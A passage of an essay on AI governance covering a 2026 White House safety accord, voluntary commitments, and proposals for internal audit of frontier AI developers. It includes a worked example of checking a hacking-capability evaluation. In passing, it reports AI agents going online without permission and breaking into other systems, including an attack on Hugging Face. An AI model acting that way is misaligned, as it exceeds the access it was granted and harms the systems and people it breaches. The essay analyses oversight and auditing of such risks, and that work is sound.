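EU law is broader on that point. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and it protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it may be difficult to use against an employer in San Francisco. Because it protects reports of legal violations, the dispute over the research exemption also matters here. The code's drafters considered existing protections limited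 and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord covers AI in general despite its name. The breach at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta had increased pressure for new rules over the summer.

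The accord is two pages long and contains four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. It also ensures that models don't hack into systems or otherwise reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
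3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The fourth commitment could make the most difference at Google, Meta and xAI, which don't seem to have an equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee. If the new committees meet the internal teams directly, safety staff at those companies would be able to raise concerns with board members regularly. If an executive presents the teams' reports instead, the committees could be as poorly informed as Silicon Valley Bank's directors were.

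The accord doesn't give the internal team any authority to stop a test or a release, and it doesn't define independence. Stock exchange rules partly make up for this in the case of the board committee, since they define an independent director as someone without a material relationship with the company. The accord has no such definition for the auditor, but the EU's code has one for outside evaluators, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Under the accord, a company can apparently choose and pay its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false emissions figures.

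The accord also has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company could make its own promises enforceable by including them in the framework it publishes under SB 53, because California requires it to follow that framework.

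### The December timetable

The accord had no dates until December 2026, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to monitor model safety; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
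| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is complying |

The dates make the pledge easier to check, but their order is odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. This could work if the auditors help write the standards, although they would then be judging controls they had helped design. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

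The description of the internal team also changed. In September its task was to check whether the controls worked, but in December it was "to monitor model safety". Most of the signatories could say they already have a team that does this. Checking the controls requires a team separate from the people who run them, but those same people could monitor the models. The deadline probably matters most at xAI, where former employees described a tiny safety team.

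### Defenders and critics of self-policing

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Both men's companies would bear the costs of stricter rules, and Nvidia sells the chips that other developers use to train their models. Trump offered a more practical defence, saying that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into".

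Trump is right about the difficulty. METR's investigators needed AI agents to read most of the records at OpenAI, and Boeing's regulator relied on the company's engineers for similar reasons. But the difficulty is also a reason to give outsiders more time and better access. Companies that police themselves already have that access, but OpenAI and Anthropic still missed or misjudged the signs that their models were breaking into other systems.

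Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more sympathetic, calling the framework "in many ways a positive step" that left some questions unanswered. None of the three works for a firm that sells audits, which would have a financial interest in the third commitment.

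Pascal's claim that nothing else can work is too strong, because companies have sometimes acted at considerable expense without a legal order, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from most customers. But he has a point about competition, because a company that gives its safety team an extra month can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the rival would face no penalty under the accord.

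### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House had collected voluntary AI safety commitments before. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only xAI had not signed the earlier commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises. The researchers searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. For each promise, a company scored 1 if its own documents showed that it had kept the promise and 0 if they did not. News reports and leaks did not count.

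The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 promises, and Apple came last with 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, which covered cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting which staff could access the weights. Together they earned about eight of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

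A company that scored zero did not necessarily break its promise. The companies had committed to publish information on only one of the eight subjects, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies that signed also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. High scores are equally hard to interpret, because the companies might have done the same things without signing.

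One of the 30 promises addressed this topic directly by committing the companies to "empowering trust and safety teams". The 2023 text didn't define this phrase, and Wang and colleagues could judge compliance only from what companies wrote about themselves. OpenAI earned the highest overall score for a period in which it reportedly repeatedly turned down its Superalignment team's requests for chips and then closed the team. A company can therefore document its safety work well even if the people doing it have little power.

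Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify their goals and what would count as evidence, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public check the results. The December timetable partly follows this advice, because a deadline to "hire an external auditor" is much more precise than a commitment to "empower" a team. But it doesn't specify what would count as evidence, and a company could meet the deadline without naming the auditor.

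The study also suggests that companies publish a progress report six months after signing, which would be the end of March 2027 for the accord. To be useful, the report would have to name the auditor and the head of the internal team, and disclose whether either can speak to the board committee without an executive present.

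## The proposal for internal audit at AI developers

The EU's code and the White House accord both call for someone inside an AI developer to check whether its risk controls work. Large companies usually give this job to internal auditors. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should do the same. Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board and judges how well the company manages its risks, though the term can also mean any check that a company carries out on itself.

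### Who would belong to each line

Schuett's 2022 paper on the three lines assigns an AI developer's staff roughly as follows.

| Line | Staff | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers, engineers and product managers | Research leads for single projects; above them, the chief technology or scientific officer |
| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance teams | Chief risk officer |
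| Third | Internal auditors | Head of internal audit |

Schuett accepts that safety researchers could do second-line work, but advises companies against assigning it to them because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That advice is now outdated, because safety teams at the largest developers already do second-line work when they write the assessments on which release decisions depend.

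Internal safety teams are not auditors, because they design many of the tests and safeguards that an auditor would have to judge. If a safety team reports that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, an auditor should ask whether the team's test could have detected that ability. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which reviewed the company's pilot sabotage report, comes fairly close to this role, but there is no public evidence that it answers to the board instead of to executives.

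### Why auditors should report to the board

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett therefore wants the board to hear from both the chief risk officer, who tells it how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit, who tells it how far to trust that account. For example, the risk officer might report that a model is below a danger threshold, and the auditor might add that the testers used a version that refused most of their requests.

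An auditor who reported to the chief executive could say the same thing, but the chief executive could keep it from the board. This matters at OpenAI, where company leadership briefs the board committee that can halt a release.

Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer whose research lead threatens to fire them could go to someone outside the lead's chain of command without taking secrets out of the company. Outside auditors could also inform the board, but they know the company less well, may not get sensitive material and usually see the company at only one point in time.

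### What the auditors would examine

Schuett did not specify what such a team would do from day to day. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap, dividing the work into three levels.

| Level | Example of a question | Cost and disruption | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for hacking ability measure what the model can really do? | High | Quickly |
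| System | Does monitoring catch misuse, and can staff contain it? | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Do the right people make release decisions, with the right information? | Low | Slowest |

The cheapest level of audit is also the easiest for a company to pass without being safe. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper, but hackers exploited a known software flaw that it had left unpatched. An AI developer would probably do best to start with system-level audits. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor who compared OpenAI's list of running tests with its list of monitored ones would have found that nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym runs. Testing the model's abilities would not have revealed the lack of monitoring.

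Auditors decide what to audit first by rating each risk, tracing how it could lead to harm and identifying the controls meant to prevent it. The board then approves a plan. The sample plan in the paper assigns 100 days to tests of hacking ability, 100 to the filters that block harmful answers and 80 to incident response.

### How often, and by whom

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. AI developers change faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. If the 100 days in the sample plan are days of one person's work, a single auditor would need 20 weeks, so the next model would be out before the audit report. Three auditors could finish in about seven weeks.

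The paper recommends yearly audits of governance and stable systems, more frequent audits where risks change quickly or after a serious incident, and automated checks of things like logging. For surprises, auditors could do a rapid review in six to eight weeks. Even that is too slow to replace an alarm, though auditors can check in advance that the alarm works. If OpenAI had ordered a rapid review around 26 May, when staff first saw agents going online without permission, the auditors would have reported between 7 and 21 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

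An AI developer can staff internal audit with its own employees or hire an outside firm. Employees know the systems and can see secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. A hired firm can start quickly and has auditing experience, but it knows less about the technology and may also want to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The arrangement can change over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

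The mixed model seems right for AI developers, but a company can let only its own auditors see the most sensitive evidence and have the specialists rely on the auditors' answers. The specialists, who are best able to spot a bad test, would then be unable to examine it.

### What the auditors would need to see

Gomez and colleagues sort information into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to make decisions. Procedural information, such as test methods, shows whether a control is well designed. Auditors need operational information, including interviews and incident records, to learn whether people follow the procedures. Technical information covers weights, logs, code and test results. Auditors cannot check a claim about a model without it.

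The *Financial Services Code* of the Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors, states that no aspect of an organisation should be off limits to them. At an AI developer, applying that principle would give more people access to model weights that are valuable enough to steal. Gomez and colleagues propose that general auditors read policies and records on ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators examine weights and dangerous test results in a "clean room", a computing environment that has no outside connection, prevents data export and logs everything they do. Time limits and query caps could reduce the risk further. In 2025, OpenAI gave the testing firm Apollo Research this kind of access to the hidden reasoning of two models.

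If a company still refuses technical access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check. This rule is valuable because the board would learn of the refusal.

### Checking one evaluation

Suppose a company writes in a system card that, before release, its staff ran a helpful-only version of a model on 200 hacking tasks, five times each. The model succeeded in 80 of the 1,000 runs, or 8%. This was below the 10% at which the company requires extra safeguards, so it released the model without them. An auditor has to find out whether the test took place as described. This hypothetical case uses several checks that Gomez and colleagues list.

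| What to check | Records and systems | People | Result if access is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tested the right model | Fingerprints of the weights; training records | Engineer who puts models into service | An older checkpoint could have taken the test |
| They completed 1,000 runs before release | Raw logs with times; the original test plan | Testers | The auditor can check only the summary |
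| The score is correct | Transcripts and scoring code, in a clean room | An independent hacking specialist | Scoring mistakes stay hidden |
| Decision-makers saw the result in time | Drafts of the report; minutes; approval record | Those who approved the release | The result could have arrived after the decision |

The auditor first identifies the version that staff tested, using a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, so their fingerprints will not match, and the auditor then follows the training records back to the point where the two versions split. If they split a month before the end of training, the tested version may have missed a month of improvement in hacking.

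The auditor then checks the 920 runs recorded as failures. If 20 of them were actually successes, the score would rise to 10%. By the 3/p rule, the auditor has to read about 140 randomly chosen failures and find none misjudged to be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 920 were misjudged.

In about a quarter of the sampled failures, the test software had crashed. The full logs show 220 such crashes. Without those runs, the model succeeded in 80 of 780, or 10.3%, which is above the threshold. That figure isn't final either, because the crashes may have affected the hardest tasks most. The auditor needs computing power to repeat the 220 runs. If the model succeeds in at least 20 of them, it should have had the extra safeguards.

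An auditor who could see only the summary could have checked only the arithmetic, that 80 out of 1,000 is 8%. Transcripts chosen by the testers would be little better, since testers who thought the crashes unimportant might leave them out. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, which selected the first records METR received.

The auditor also has to talk to the testers without their manager present. The testers may say they knew about the crashes but had no time to repeat the runs before the launch. The logs would not show this, and it would change the recommendation from fixing the software to allowing more time for tests.

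Even a perfect audit result would show only that the staff did what they said they did. If they gave the model poor tools or clumsy instructions, it could have failed tasks that a skilled attacker would get it to complete. Judging whether the tools and instructions were good enough requires someone who knows how to get the best performance out of a model.

### Objections and replies

Schuett concedes that audits cause friction, and estimates that they could have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months if auditors had found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment. But he argues that a delay can also help the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because auditors checking safeguards against catastrophe would probably not have examined a marketing demonstration. A better reply is that most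 system and governance audits don't have to delay a release. But audits still take time from the people being audited, who are often the safety staff. If a team has one week to test a model, spending two days answering auditors' questions would leave too little time for testing.

Executives may also gain influence over auditors who are formally independent. Schuett recommends outside auditors and other external checks as a complement. This helps only if the outsiders are more independent than the insiders, and a firm that the company chooses and pays may not be. It would help more to give the board control over the pay and dismissal of the head of audit. But the auditors can't be more independent than the board they report to. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who act on an audit he dislikes.

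The shortage of qualified people is probably the hardest practical problem. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and most of the best judges of model evaluations already work on them, at developers or at organisations like METR. A developer could move some of its testers into audit, but they would need a waiting period before judging tests they had helped design. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI, training AI specialists in auditing, and using AI to help both groups. Using AI for this needs care, as METR found when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face attack.

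The danger of leaking secrets is easier to manage. A few employees in a clean room add little to the risk a developer already accepts from its researchers, and a safety team needs a similar environment for its own work.

Other critics question the purpose of internal audit. According to the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice*, the auditors' main job is to help the board and senior management "protect the assets, reputation and sustainability of the organisation". A model that helps a terrorist mostly harms people outside the company. The developer and the public share some interests, since a catastrophe would also ruin the developer, but a company may accept a small chance of catastrophe that the public would not. A board could extend the auditors' mandate to cover harm to outsiders, but it would need to do so explicitly.

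Auditors also need clear commitments to audit against. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The best policy, Anthropic's, earned 34%, and many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. Because an auditor can't find a breach of a promise to act "as appropriate", there is reason to let auditors criticise the framework itself, as functional safety assessors can criticise a specification.

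Internal audits could also create false confidence. Schuett expects the first AI developer with an internal audit function to get good publicity, so a company might set one up more for the publicity than for the scrutiny. There is little evidence from outside AI to settle the question. Some studies link internal audit to better controls and less fraud, but examiners found the work of Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors deficient.

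### Does any developer have one?

As of December 2026, no leading AI developer seems to have publicly described an internal audit team that checks how it manages catastrophic risks. Several have internal auditors for other purposes.

OpenAI comes closest to this proposal. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, a job advertisement that was online in mid-2026, describes an audit team that the company is building "from the ground up". The work includes model governance, security monitoring and human oversight of AI, so it could cover the failures behind the Hugging Face breach. The advertisement doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities or the Preparedness Framework. A second OpenAI advertisement, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, is mainly about finance and compliance.

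Both jobs are listed under Finance. The advertisements promise independence and reporting to the board, but also mention reporting to executives and do not specify who can dismiss the head of the team. Both jobs come with shares in the company, which would give the auditors a financial interest in successful launches. The technology role calls for at least 12 years' experience in fields such as cybersecurity or technology audit, but not for experience evaluating models.

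Anthropic also has an internal audit team, and its published vacancies concern financial reporting. One, *Head of IT SOX*, is named after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial controls at listed companies. The advertisement for another, *Head of Business Controls*, mentions preparing to sell shares to the public. The team may have other duties that the advertisements leave out.

Google and Meta are older listed companies. Schuett found in 2022 that large technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, but that these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. It is not publicly known whether these auditors now assess dangerous capabilities, or whether xAI has auditors who assess Grok.

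The safety frameworks contain little more about internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI and Meta, zero for internal audit. Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it was unclear whether the auditors would judge the risks or only the paperwork. Anthropic got 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI got 10% each. Of the developers named here, all but OpenAI and Microsoft have since published new frameworks, so some of the scores may be out of date.

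The EU's code could encourage more companies to create internal audit teams, since it suggests that a head of internal audit could report to the board. But the text, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes internal auditors only "if available" among those who might hold responsibilities.

Experts seem to support internal audit. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and others, 51 people from AI developers, universities and civil society rated 50 proposed safety practices, including internal audit, and on average they agreed with every one. Support was highest, at 98%, for practices such as risk assessments before release and outside audits of models. The survey was sent to 92 people, and those who replied may have favored such measures more than those who did not. It is also easy to agree with a list of good practices, and the survey did not ask how long a delay respondents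 would accept to let auditors finish.
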